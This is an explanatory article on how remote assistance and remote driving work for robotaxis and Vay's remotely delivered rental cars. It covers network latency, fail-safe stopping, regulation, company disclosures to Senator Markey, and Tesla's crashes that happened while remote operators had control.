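| Company | Where assistants work | Frequency of sessions | Whether assistance contributed to a crash or near-miss |
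|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | "Varies" | Repeats that staff do not operate the truck |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Confidential | Confidential; refers to federal crash data |
| Motional | Nevada | No figure | None |
| Nuro | United States | No figure | No direct answer; reports no at-fault incidents in 1.7 million autonomous miles |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Confidential | Confidential |
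| Zoox | United States | No figure | Refers to its public crash reports |

Only Motional answered the question about crashes with a plain denial. That denial carries less weight than it would from a fully driverless service because, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Motional's vehicles typically run with a person aboard to supervise. Aurora's reply does not answer the question, because a specialist who never operates a truck could still contribute to a crash by giving it bad advice.

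Waymo did not disclose at least one incident that soon became public. On January 12, 2026, five weeks before McNamara signed his letter, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote agent whether the bus had active signals. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the agent wrongly answered "No," and the car drove past. There was no collision, but this was arguably the kind of near-miss the senator had asked about. The NTSB made the agent's role public on March 3. Waymo says it publishes the narratives of its collision reports without redactions, but those reports need not include an illegal pass that causes no collision.

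Waymo gives two reasons for not disclosing how often its vehicles request help. It says disclosure would help competitors, and that the raw number would be misleading because the ADS resolves most questions before anyone answers. Cruise's experience partly supports the second reason, since headlines presented every session as a car relying on a person, whether or not a person had done anything. But the senator also asked for the share of sessions in which human input changed the plan. That figure would correct for the problem, so only the commercial reason applies to withholding it.

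Waymo's published totals give a rough upper limit on how much help its cars receive. About 70 agents on duty around the clock work some 42 million seconds a week, which is at most about 10.6 seconds per mile over four million miles of driving. Cruise's cars were in remote sessions 2 to 4% of the time, or 6 to 12 seconds per mile at the same assumed 12 mph. Waymo's cars may need far less help than the upper limit, because agents also spend time idle, on breaks between requests, or dealing with collisions, but the totals don't show how much less.

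The senator's office criticized the replies in its report, which describes "a stunning lack of transparency" and a patchwork of safety practices, with no federal standards for remote assistance. The letters confirm that practices vary. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work seven hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days, whereas Cruise required two weeks of training before its agents started. Longer training or shorter shifts do not prove that one company's agents perform better, and nobody outside the companies has the results needed to compare them.

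The first charge also fairly describes what the companies refused to publish. The office goes further, arguing that frequent assistance would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. Level 4 sets no limit on how often a vehicle may receive remote help, so the missing figures matter more for judging how the service would cope with a surge in requests, or how many chances staff have to give a wrong answer, than for judging those claims.

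The office was especially critical of Waymo's staff in the Philippines. According to a later release from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, disclosed at a Senate hearing on February 4 that the company used assistants overseas. The agents in the Philippines, about half of Waymo's total, must hold a Philippine driver's license but not an American one. In its report, the senator's office calls this an unprecedented safety risk. McNamara replies that the agents learn the road rules of the places where the cars drive, pass a test for each type of request, and leave the most complex emergencies to American colleagues.

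Evidence is lacking on whether overseas agents make more mistakes. The report uses the school bus incident to raise the question of whether the agent held a US license, but according to the NTSB page it cites, that agent was in Novi, Michigan. The incident is therefore poor evidence against assistants abroad, though it is good evidence that an assistant can give a wrong answer.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, a commentary on the hearing, Koopman (2026) attacks the companies' account on different grounds, insisting that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that the industry is putting off the question of accountability. Under SAE's definitions, an agent who only answers questions is not a remote driver. But a company that proves its staff never steer still hasn't answered Koopman's underlying question, which is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant, taken together,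 are acceptably safe.

On March 31, Markey asked the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate the industry's practices. He also promised legislation on where assistants may work, their qualifications, communication delays and reporting. In November 2026, a revised bill in Washington, DC, followed that would let the city's Department of For-Hire Vehicles limit remote operators' hours, require them to hold a driver's license, and set the ratio of operators to vehicles (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*).

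## How a person drives a car from a distance

In remote driving, the car sends images to a person at a desk, who sends commands back. The images and commands must keep flowing for as long as the car is moving.

### From the camera to the wheels

Much of the public detail comes from Vay, whose remote drivers bring rental cars to customers. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) describes an electric Kia that Vay fitted with extra cameras, antennas, modems and a safety controller. Ole Hans, who co-wrote the paper, works for Vay. The car's exterior microphones pick up traffic noise, including sirens, and a computer compresses the video so that a mobile network can carry it. According to Vay's *Technology*, its cars connect to several cellular networks at once. Deutsche Telekom explains that if one connection is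 too weak, the signal can still arrive over another.

The remote driver sits in front of three screens, wears headphones, and uses an ordinary car's steering wheel, pedals and column switches. In *Learning from Disengagements* (2025), Hans and Adamy write that the wheel also gives artificial force feedback. The desk converts the driver's movements into digital commands and sends them to the car, where controllers pass them to the actuators, the devices that turn the wheels and apply the brakes.

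Sending video to the driver and steering commands back to the car takes time. In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) measured both delays on a research car in Luxembourg. They attached motion sensors to the steering wheels at the driver's desk and in the car to time how long the car's wheel took to follow the driver's. They also lit an LED in front of the car's camera and timed how long the light took to appear on the driver's screen. Over a commercial 5G network, the median delay was 190 milliseconds for the picture and 311 for the steering, about half a second in total. The 4G results were nearly the same.

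| Step | Approximate delay (ms) |
|---|---|
| Camera | 120 |
| Preparing the video | 39 |
| Network, car to desk | 15 |
| Processing the video at the desk | 11 |
| Screen | 8 |
| Reading the driver's steering wheel | 5 |
| Processing the command | 20 |
| Network, desk to car | 10 |
| Car's steering response | 270 |

The network accounted for only about 25 of the 500 milliseconds, so a faster network would have shortened this car's delay only slightly. Provost and colleagues calculated the two largest items by subtracting the other steps from the totals. The car was parked and the desk was in a nearby building, so the test provides little evidence about driving through patches of weak coverage. *Low latency communication over commercially available LTE and remote driving* (2022) likewise lists camera capture and screen refresh among the sources of delay. Both depend on the frame rate, since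 even at 60 frames per second a new picture comes only every 17 milliseconds.

### What the remote driver loses

A person in the driver's seat feels the car slow down and lean in a turn. A remote driver gets most of that information from a screen, where camera angles can distort distance and speed. Vay's screens therefore show acceleration and braking forces, the current delay, and lines marking the car's planned path. They also mark a meter of clearance on each side of the path, which helps when someone might open the door of a parked car.

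These aids only partly make up for the loss. When Hans and Adamy surveyed 19 of Vay's remote drivers, 11 called braking a challenge. One wrote that "figuring out the braking pressure when coming to a stop can be difficult." Another said it was easy to forget how quickly electric cars accelerate.

Remote drivers improve with practice. Hans and Adamy studied 25 trainees who drove more than 14,000 km in Las Vegas with a safety driver in the car. The safety drivers stepped in 183 times because of the trainees' mistakes, and the rate fell steeply over a trainee's first 400 km before leveling off. Only two of those cases involved a significant chance of damage to the car. The trainees drove in daylight and dry weather on streets with limits of up to 35 mph, and the count excludes technical failures. The study is good evidence that people can learn the job, but it doesn't measure how safe the whole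 system is.

### How far the car travels during the delay

The distance a car covers during the delay is its speed multiplied by the delay. At 300 milliseconds, a car covers about 1.3 meters at 10 mph and 4 meters at 30 mph before a command based on the last image can take effect. With the Luxembourg car's half-second delay, the distances would be 2.2 and 6.7 meters.

The driver's reaction time adds to this delay. Suppose a driver takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 6.5 m/s². From 30 mph, someone sitting in the car would stop in about 27 meters, while a remote driver with a 300-millisecond delay would need about 31 meters.

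*Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles* (2021) warns that a large delay can make control unstable. A driver who turns the wheel to correct a drift may see no change at first, turn it further, and then have to steer back the other way.

The tolerable delay depends heavily on speed. Bulletin's *Sicherer Betrieb fahrerloser automatisierter Fahrzeuge* (2026) describes Swiss slalom tests in which vehicles remained maneuverable at up to 6 km/h with a constant network delay of as much as 850 milliseconds. At that speed, a vehicle travels 1.4 meters during the delay, about as far as a car going 10 mph travels in 300 milliseconds. The operators found the long delays demanding but manageable with training.

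Fixed limits on delay are harder to defend. Provost and colleagues cite a finding that delay becomes unacceptable above 500 milliseconds, but it comes from a study of multiplayer computer games. They also cite a recommended maximum of 170 milliseconds from a review of remotely operated robots. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

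German law combines a fixed limit with a speed rule. The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), the federal transport ministry's ordinance on remote driving, took effect on December 1, 2025. It allows 0.2 seconds for the picture and the command together. Above that, the system must warn the driver and display a lower speed, at which the car travels no farther during the longer delay than it did at 0.2 seconds:

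*v*(new) = *v* × 0.2 / *t*

If a car is traveling at 50 km/h and the delay is 0.25 seconds, the system calculates a new speed of 40 km/h. If the delay is still 0.25 seconds once the car has slowed to that speed, the system repeats the calculation and gets 32 km/h. The remote driver is responsible for slowing the car, taking the traffic into account.

Under the ordinance, the command delay ends when the command reaches the actuators, so it leaves out the time the car then takes to respond. Measured that way, the Luxembourg car's delay would be about 230 milliseconds instead of 500. A car could therefore meet the German limit and still take much longer than 200 milliseconds to respond.

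### The delays companies reported for advice

The delays companies reported to Senator Markey in 2026 are similar, but nearly all are for remote assistance. Most are also one-way figures, whereas a remote driver has to wait for the picture to arrive and then for the command to reach the car.

| Company | Reported delay | One way? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms for US centers, 250 ms for centers abroad (medians) | Yes |
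| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, vehicle to center; 500 ms at worst | Yes for the range; not stated for the worst case |
| Motional | 300 ms, vehicle to assistant; 80 ms, assistant to vehicle | Yes, each direction separately |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Yes |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | Not stated |
| Aurora | No figure | |
| Tesla | No figure | |

Motional's two figures add up to 380 milliseconds. If a person were driving one of its cars at 30 mph over that connection, the car would travel about 5 meters before a command could take effect, not counting any delay in the car's own controls. Motional's staff advise the car instead of driving it. The car either stands still while it waits for advice or keeps moving with its ADS ready to brake, so the delay does not slow its response to a pedestrian.

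Tesla is the exception. Its staff may drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, so its missing latency figure matters most. At that speed, the car travels about 45 centimeters farther for every 100 milliseconds of delay.

### Safeguards while the connection works

Remote driving companies try to keep their cars away from bad connections. Vay checks coverage before it adds streets to its operating area, and the car monitors the connection as it drives. Hans, Walter and Ross write in *Our remote driving-first approach* that Vay ran more than 1,000 tests on private ground, adding different delays while remote drivers carried out maneuvers, to find which delays still let them control the car safely. If the delay is too large or lasts too long, the car slows down by itself, stopping if necessary, and turns on its hazard lights. The article does not give the thresholds, so outsiders cannot compare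 them with the German limit.

The German ordinance limits remotely driven cars to 80 km/h. Before a remote driver may set off, the system must confirm that the data connections work, that the car is inside its approved area, and that the driver has logged in and is fit to drive. The car must also be able to detect a lost connection on its own.

Many ordinary cars have automatic emergency braking, which can act faster than a remote driver when a collision is imminent, but it cannot replace the driver. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* that engineers design it to reduce the harm from a crash and that it does not guarantee avoiding one. Lane-keeping and similar Level 1 and 2 features cannot take over either if the connection is lost, because they need a person to supervise them.

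### When the connection fails

A Level 4 car within its design conditions can find a suitable place to stop if it loses its connection. A car without an ADS may lack the software to recognize a clear shoulder, judge whether a cyclist is in the way, and steer onto the shoulder. Vay promises an automatic "safe, controlled stop" after a network or hardware fault, but does not say that the car can find its own way to the roadside.

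The simplest response is to brake in the lane. A car braking fairly firmly, at 3.41 m/s², from 50 km/h needs about 28 meters and four seconds to stop. If the road bends within that distance, a car that cannot steer itself may leave its lane.

When a remotely driven car stops because it has lost its connection, the car behind is also at risk, because its driver can't see the reason for the stop as they could with a red light or a child in the road. Brettin and colleagues simulated this situation using drone recordings of traffic on a straight city street. For about 186,000 moments when one vehicle was following another, they simulated the front vehicle braking to a stop and varied the following driver's reaction time. The ranges below come from two models of how that driver brakes.

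| Following driver's reaction time | Collisions when the front car brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Collisions when it brakes at 1.71 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

These percentages are not crash rates for remote driving, because Brettin and colleagues did not model how often connections fail or how often someone is following closely when one does. Many of the moments came from the same pairs of vehicles, and the driver behind could brake but not swerve. The simulation does show that stopping in the lane can be unsafe, even on a city street.

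Gentler braking gives the driver behind more time to react, but the car travels farther and may hit something ahead. At half the braking force, it needs about 56 meters to stop from 50 km/h. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have proposed a "free corridor", in which the screen shows the path the car would follow if it lost its connection, and the remote driver drives so that this path stays clear. The car needs some ability to steer itself to follow the path. Brettin and colleagues object that a long corridor may be impossible to keep clear on a busy street, while a short one forces the car to brake hard. A pedestrian hidden behind a parked van could also step into the corridor after the connection is lost.

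The German ordinance requires a car that loses its connection to reach a minimal risk condition by itself without endangering others. It allows automated functions less capable than an ADS to do this. Developers are largely left to work out how such a car should protect the driver behind it.

Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), including Hans of Vay, propose a stricter rule in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*. They would allow remote driving only where the vehicle can carry out a suitable emergency maneuver by itself, using a system built for that purpose. A good connection would not be enough, because nobody can guarantee one.

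Having an ADS does not always solve the problem. In their example, an automated car reaches roadworks that its ADS cannot handle, and a remote driver drives it through. If the connection fails halfway, the remote driver loses control while the ADS is outside the conditions its designers planned for. The car may then be no better prepared to stop safely than one without an ADS.

A widespread network failure would affect many cars at once. *Vay deployment of tele driven cars* (2024), a commentary on the company's launch, asks whether a disaster such as an earthquake could leave a whole fleet stranded in traffic lanes, blocking emergency vehicles. Connecting each car to several networks helps only if at least one of them keeps working.

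### Software that corrects the driver

In shared control, the remote driver still uses a steering wheel and pedals, but software in the car checks each command before carrying it out. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* describes controllers that accept safe commands and override those that would cause a collision or take the car off the road. Some systems intervene less. According to Bogdoll and colleagues, software from Voyage, a former self-driving car developer, limited the car's speed or stopped it when the remote driver was heading into danger.

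*Steer with Me* (Schimpe and Diermeyer, 2020) describes a controller that corrects a remote driver's steering. The controller predicts where the car is going and gives every obstacle a "potential," a value that rises as the car gets closer. When there is a risk of collision, it changes the driver's steering to keep that value below a set maximum.

The shape the software draws around an obstacle matters in tight spaces. An ordinary ellipse large enough to contain a parked car also covers some of the free road beside it. Schimpe and Diermeyer used higher-order ellipses, which have the general form

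(*x*/*a*)ⁿ + (*y*/*b*)ⁿ = 1

When *n* = 2, the shape is an ordinary ellipse. Larger even values of *n* bring it closer to a rectangle, so the controller can use more of the gap. The design was tested only in simulation.

Shared control can make up for some of the driver's late or misjudged commands, because the software reacts to what the car's sensors detect now, while the driver sees a delayed picture. It works only if the sensors and the software that interprets them are reliable, and it requires equipment that a basic remotely driven car doesn't need. It can also confuse the driver when the car doesn't go the way they steer. *Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles*, which gives the software final authority, therefore calls for feedback that shows the driver what the software is about to do.

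*Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* still counts shared control as remote driving and notes that it remains vulnerable to network problems. Software that only corrects a driver's commands cannot work once those commands stop arriving, so the car still needs a safe way to stop.

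## Vay's remotely driven rental cars

Vay uses remote driving to deliver and collect rental cars in Las Vegas. A remote driver brings an empty electric car to the customer, who then drives it. At the end of the rental, the customer either parks the car or hands it back to a remote driver. Vay does not offer taxi rides, so customers do all the driving while they are in the car.

### One rental from order to return

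The customer places a pin on a map in Vay's app where the car should come. According to Vay's *Help & FAQ*, the request may stay in a queue until a remote driver is free. The driver then connects to a car and drives it to the pin, or as close as traffic and parking rules allow. If the customer isn't there, the driver waits a few minutes and then parks nearby if possible.

The customer unlocks the car with the app and sits in the driver's seat. The remote driver greets the customer through the car's speaker and hands over control, but the customer must wait for the remote driver's confirmation before setting off. The remote driver is then "completely disconnected." The customer can contact support through the app, but nobody is watching the road remotely.

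During the rental, the customer can lock the car, go shopping and come back to it. Nobody drives the car during these stops. It has no ADS, and Vay reminds customers that after they walk away, the car "will not move itself".

The customer can end the rental by parking in a free public space inside the service area or by using what Vay calls Remote Valet. With Remote Valet, the customer pulls over, requests a remote driver and stays in the car until one connects, which can take a few minutes. The driver says over the speaker when it is safe to get out, and cannot take over while a door is open or anyone is inside. Once the customer has left, the driver parks the car or takes it to someone else. Remote Valet is most useful on the Strip, the city's main casino street, where customers can rarely end a rental by parking the car themselves.

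This procedure avoids one of the hardest problems in automated driving, getting a person to take over a moving vehicle at short notice. Vay's handovers happen while the car is stationary, and the two people can talk to each other. The rule that the car must be empty also means a lost connection endangers people around the car but no passenger.

Some rentals involve no remote driver. A customer can walk to a parked Vay car at any hour, drive it and park it again. Remote delivery and Remote Valet run only from 5:00 a.m. to 12:30 a.m.

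### From Hamburg to Las Vegas

Thomas von der Ohe, Fabrizio Scelsi and Bogdan Djukic founded Vay in Berlin in 2018. Hamburg Business' *Hamburg and Vay put remote-controlled cars on roads* (2021) reports that the company and the city of Hamburg planned to open a rental service in the Bergedorf district in 2022. By the end of that year, Vay had a permit only for tests. The company had driven in Berlin and Hamburg for more than three years with a safety driver aboard, according to Vay's *Remote driving enables driving without a driver in the car* (2022). Hamburg's transport authority would now let it test without one in a predefined part of Bergedorf. In February 2023, a Vay car drove a set route through Hamburg with nobody inside, which Vay describes as a first for a public road in Europe.

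Later that year, Vay began remotely driving empty cars in Las Vegas. Electrek's *Vay begins remotely operated drives in Las Vegas without a human present* notes that a competitor, Halo.car, had already started doing so there in June. DW's *German firm starts remote-driving car service in Las Vegas* (2024) reported that Vay opened its service to paying customers in January 2024. Vay (2025) says it launched in the United States because Germany had no clear regulatory path at the time.

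The service began with two cars around the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, and the city's arts district. The growth figures below all come from Vay or its chief executive, von der Ohe. AFP's *German startup Vay bets on remote drivers* (2025) and the Las Vegas Review-Journal (2025) reported the early figures, and the later ones appeared in the company's announcements and newsletters.

| Date | Cars | Trips since launch |
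|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2 | |
| January 2025 | 30 | 6,000 |
| March 2025 | 50 | Over 10,000 |
| July 2025 | | Over 17,000 |
| End of 2025 | 100 | |
| Early 2026 | | Over 50,000 |
| April 2026 | 175 | Over 60,000 |
| Summer 2026 | | 100,000 |

The early fleet numbers are approximate. The Review-Journal reported 50 cars in March 2025, but The Next Web's *We rode a remote-driven EV through Berlin* (2025) put the fleet at 40 a month later.

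The newest trip figure comes from Vay's newsletter *In this edition*, published before a July 29 conference that it lists as upcoming. Vay therefore took more than two years to reach its first 60,000 trips and about three months to add most of the next 40,000. If the fleet still had 175 cars, each made roughly two and a half trips a day over those three months.

These are customers' trips, so they don't show how often anyone drove a car remotely. A customer who picks up a parked car and parks it again adds one trip to the count but needs no remote driver. A single rental can also involve two remote drives, one to deliver the car and one to take it away.

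By April 2026, remote delivery covered the Strip, Chinatown, other busy central neighborhoods and northeast Las Vegas, according to Vay (2026). The summer newsletter announced a further extension. Customers may drive well beyond this area, and 105.7 Maxima's *Vay Grows Remote-Driving Rental Fleet to 175 Cars in Las Vegas* mentions day trips to the Grand Canyon. However, customers have to bring the car back to end the rental, and they cannot end it at the airport.

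105.7 Maxima reports that the larger fleet cut waits from up to 30 minutes to about 10. More cars help because the nearest one is likely to be closer, but they don't help a customer who is waiting for a remote driver.

Vay converts its own cars at a workshop in nearby Henderson that can equip up to 16 Kias a week for remote driving, and it employed about 150 people in April 2026, according to Vegas Inc's *Las Vegas-based Vay remote driving service growing, planning expansions* (2026). At that time, Vay was planning to hire more staff and open in other American cities. Vay had announced in *In this edition* (2025) that Grab, a Southeast Asian ride-hailing company, would invest $60 million, and up to $410 million if the two companies reached agreed milestones. By November 2026, however, Vay's help page stated that there were "no immediate expansion plans" beyond the Las Vegas Valley.

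### What operates in Europe

Vay has tested in Germany for years but has not opened a paid rental service there. In April 2025, a reporter from The Next Web rode through Berlin in a Vay car controlled by a remote driver a few blocks away, with a safety driver aboard because the rules required one. However, heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads* reports that Vay had tested in Berlin and Hamburg for several years without safety staff. Vay's own announcements fit The Next Web's account better, since they describe years of tests with someone aboard, followed by a permit for one part of Hamburg.

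Germany's ordinance on remote driving took effect in December 2025 and removed the need for individual exemptions. Vay had welcomed the ordinance that summer and said the company would be ready to proceed once the final details were settled. According to its *Our service* page, Vay was still working with partners on a European service in spring 2026.

In February 2025, two subsidiaries of D'Ieteren put two remotely driven cars into Belgium's Port of Antwerp-Bruges, using Vay's technology. Ush drives the cars remotely, and Poppy rents them to employees of Boluda, a maritime services company. Vay's *Ush and Poppy launch Belgium's first remote-driven car service* (2025) describes a test phase on a defined route, with a safety driver in the vehicle for the first rides. Tech.eu's *Belgium's 1st remote-driven car service debuts, pioneering Europe's first revenue-generating driverless operations*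 (2025) presents the service as Europe's first driverless operation to earn revenue, although the first rides were not driverless.

Ush planned to cover the whole port without a safety driver by the end of 2025, and Poppy hoped to open in the city of Antwerp from 2026. The Port of Antwerp-Bruges also gave 2026 as the planned date for a full commercial launch. These dates all come from announcements made at the start of the project, so they do not show that the safety driver has since left the car.

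The other European approvals went to Elmo, an Estonian company, rather than to Vay. Popular Science's *What is teledriving?* reported in early 2024 that Elmo had received approval to operate in Lithuania. Estonia later approved Elmo's automatic braking system, which lets its cars travel faster with nobody inside, according to TechRadar's *Teledriving takes off*. These approvals don't show how many paying customers Elmo serves with empty cars.

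### Training, speed and safety engineering

Vay trains its remote drivers at its Teledrive Academy. Its first American remote driver, hired in May 2023, completed the program before the company began driving on public roads in Las Vegas. Vay calls the training rigorous, but Hans and Adamy's study of trainees is better evidence that remote drivers improve with practice.

Vay's remote drivers can work far from the car. The company has driven cars in Berlin from Barcelona, heise online reports, although its drivers for Las Vegas work in downtown Las Vegas. Besides cameras and microphones, the cars carry GPS, radar and ultrasound sensors, according to DW.

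In late 2024, NVIDIA's *Driving Mobility Forward, Vay Brings Advanced Automotive Solutions to Roads* gave the cars' top speed under remote control as 26 mph. With the same braking force, a car stops in about 45% less distance from that speed than from 35 mph. Vay may have changed the limit since then. Von der Ohe told 105.7 Maxima in 2026 that "our remote drivers can't speed," which suggests software enforces some limit.

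Vay cites two international standards for its safety engineering. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning vehicle electronics, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity. TÜV SÜD, which later audited Waymo's remote assistance, examined Vay's system against both standards in 2022 and endorsed it. Hamburg required this endorsement before allowing tests without a safety driver.

The endorsement is meaningful evidence that Vay took faults and intruders seriously in its design. But TechRadar overstates it by writing that TÜV SÜD confirmed the technology is "indeed safe," because a system can handle electronic faults well and still give its driver a poor view of a cyclist.

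Vay says its system "is designed to be as safe as having someone in the driver's seat." That is an aim, and only crash data could establish whether Vay has achieved it. The company also argues that remote driving can reduce four main causes of fatal city crashes: alcohol or drugs, speeding, distraction and fatigue. Supervisors at a driving center can send home a driver who is drunk or exhausted. But this benefit applies only while a remote driver is driving, and the customer who takes over may be as tired or distracted as any other driver. Vay manages that risk as an ordinary rental company would, by checking customers' driving records and barring those under 21 from starting trips between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

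Nexar and Vay (2026) announced a plan in March to add an AI model that predicts incidents, starting with Vay's engineering fleet. The announcement therefore does not show that customers' cars have the model.

A Las Vegas taxi driver has accused a remotely driven Vay car of running a red light near the Sphere, an entertainment venue. According to Hoodline's *Vegas Cabbie* (2026), which draws on reporting by the television station FOX5, the taxi driver had a green light and two passengers, and braked hard as the rental car crossed in front. The taxi's dashcam recorded the near miss. One case is weak evidence of how often remote drivers make mistakes. Customers also drive these cars, so anyone counting incidents has to establish who was in control each time.

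Vay's April 2026 announcement gives the number of cars and rides, but not the number of crashes or the total miles its remote drivers have driven. Outsiders would need both missing figures to compare crash rates between remote and ordinary driving.

### Why Vay uses human drivers

Two of Vay's founders had worked on driverless vehicles, von der Ohe at Zoox and Scelsi on autonomous shuttles. They chose remote driving partly because it was cheaper to develop. Von der Ohe told AFP that Vay did not have to "run massive amounts of simulations" to be safe, because a human driver makes the decisions. Vay's cameras cost far less than the lidar (laser sensors) that many robotaxis use. In an interview that Popular Science quotes, he said that a person can handle roadworks, emergencies and left turns across oncoming traffic, which are difficult for software.

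The drawback is that each delivery fully occupies a remote driver from start to finish, whereas a Waymo agent may spend a few seconds on a question and move on. Vay limits the driver's time per rental by having customers drive themselves. After a delivery, the remote driver can "teleport" to another car. Each driver handles only one car at a time, but The Next Web reports that one driver can handle up to 10 cars a day.

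Vay's prices suggest that remote drivers' time is still expensive. In spring 2026, it advertised delivered cars for 35 cents a minute, so a 15-minute drive cost $5.25. By November, it was charging a 99-cent base fare, 25 cents a minute and 60 cents a mile, plus $2.99 for remote delivery. At those rates, a five-mile, 15-minute drive cost $7.74, or $10.73 with delivery. Vay guarantees a price at least 50% below ride-hailing only when customers both pick up and park the car themselves.

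Popular Science also objects that customers still have to drive. They can't work or watch a film on the way, as they could in a robotaxi. This became a practical problem for Vay when Waymo opened its robotaxi service to the public in Las Vegas on September 14, 2026 (Herger, 2026, *Waymo nimmt Robotaxibetrieb in Las Vegas auf*). A robotaxi takes less effort for a single ride across town, but Vay's cars still suit some trips better, such as a day of errands with the shopping locked in the trunk.

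Vay has long planned to add automation. In 2022, it said it would introduce autonomous functions gradually, using data from remote driving. Von der Ohe told DW in 2024 that he expected "a decade or two" in which software would do part of the driving and remote drivers the rest. A year later, he told AFP that Vay's approach had "nothing to do with autonomous driving." That fits the current rental service but not the company's plans. Vay also already provides remote drivers for Kodiak's autonomous trucks.

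Von der Ohe also wants carmakers to build remote driving into private cars, so that a remote driver could take owners home after they have been drinking. The owner would then be in the car if the connection failed. Vay's Las Vegas service avoids this risk because its remote drivers only drive empty cars.

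## Cases between advice and control

A Vay employee who remotely steers a rental car to a hotel is driving it, while a Waymo agent who confirms which lane a row of cones closes is giving advice. Remote workers are harder to classify when they move a stuck car a few meters, order a car to stop, or take over a truck that normally drives itself.

Three questions help distinguish remote driving from remote assistance: who sets the vehicle's speed and steering, whether the vehicle can reject a command, and whether a late command is dangerous. In a clear case of remote driving, a person sets the speed and steering, the vehicle carries out every command, and a late command can cause a crash. In a clear case of remote assistance, the vehicle sets its own speed and steering and can reject a command, and a late command is not dangerous.

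### Tesla's last resort

Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025. Karen Steakley, its director of public policy, told Senator Markey in a March 26, 2026, reply that remote staff help only at the request of the ADS or a rider. They can advise the car, change its path, or send what Steakley calls discrete commands, such as unlocking the doors, restarting a system, changing the destination, and "nudging" the car forward or backward. If nothing else works, they may take direct control.

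An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Steakley is stricter and says direct control starts only from a standstill. The system also limits acceleration, and checks the connection and the car's condition before accepting commands. Tesla allows this so that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

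Under SAE's definition, direct control is remote driving. Steakley nearly concedes this, writing that Tesla's cars "are not remotely driven under normal operations." The ADS has to grant the operator access, so the car can block the takeover. Steakley does not explain whether it can then block individual steering or accelerator commands. A late command is dangerous whenever the car is moving, although the speed limit reduces how far the car travels before the command arrives.

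The nudges are harder to classify as advice or control. Steakley describes them only as low-speed, short-distance repositioning. The operator chooses the direction and the moment, but the ADS may or may not steer and look for obstacles while the car moves. If somebody steps behind the car just after the operator sends this single command, the car's own sensors or a second command would have to stop the car. A remote driver who is watching could brake, even if late.

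### Five crashes under remote control

American companies must report robotaxi crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Tesla withheld its crash descriptions as confidential until May 2026, when it released those for its first 17 reports. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces them in slightly shortened form. In two of the crashes, a remote operator had control. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* reports a third such crash, and *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) reports two more from August.

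| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed | Did Tesla record a remote operator in the form's driver field? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | Metal fence | 8 mph | No |
| January 2026 | Austin | Construction barricade | 9 mph | No |
| May 2026 | Houston | Tree stump | 2 mph | Yes |
| August 2026 | Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph | Yes |
| August 2026 | Austin | Dumpster | About 1 mph | Yes |

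The total was still five in late November, when NHTSA's data ran through September, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla.

In the July 2025 crash, the ADS would not move forward from the side of the street, and the safety monitor in the car asked for help. The remote operator accelerated, turned left across the street, mounted the curb and hit the fence. In January, a safety monitor asked for help with navigation, and the operator drove straight ahead into the barricade, scraping a fender and a tire.

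Sources disagree about where the safety monitors sat. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* puts them behind the wheel in both crashes, whereas *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes—and the Humans Involved* says Tesla's monitors sit in the passenger seat. A monitor in the passenger seat would have had fewer ways to stop the remote operator's mistake than one behind the wheel, who could have braked or steered away from the fence.

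Both crashes happened before Steakley wrote to the senator, who had asked for details of any crash to which remote assistance had contributed. In the letter, Steakley did not answer that question or say how often staff step in. Steakley wrote that answering some of the senator's questions would reveal trade secrets.

The Houston crash shows that a job title is weak evidence of whether a remote worker was advising or driving. The car had stopped on a dead-end street, and Tesla wrote that a "remote assistance operator" was helping to "recover the vehicle" when it ran onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden stump. That sounds like advice, but Tesla entered "Remote (Commercial / Test)" in the form's driver field, which identifies the person as the driver.

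In Dallas, the car was stuck between a concrete mixer truck and a parked SUV. In the August crash in Austin, it was in an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster. Network delay probably contributed little to either crash. At 0.4 mph, a car moves about 5 centimeters in 300 milliseconds, so the operator in Dallas may instead have misjudged a narrow gap on a screen. At 9 mph, the speed of the barricade crash, a car moves about 1.2 meters in the same time, so delay could have mattered more.

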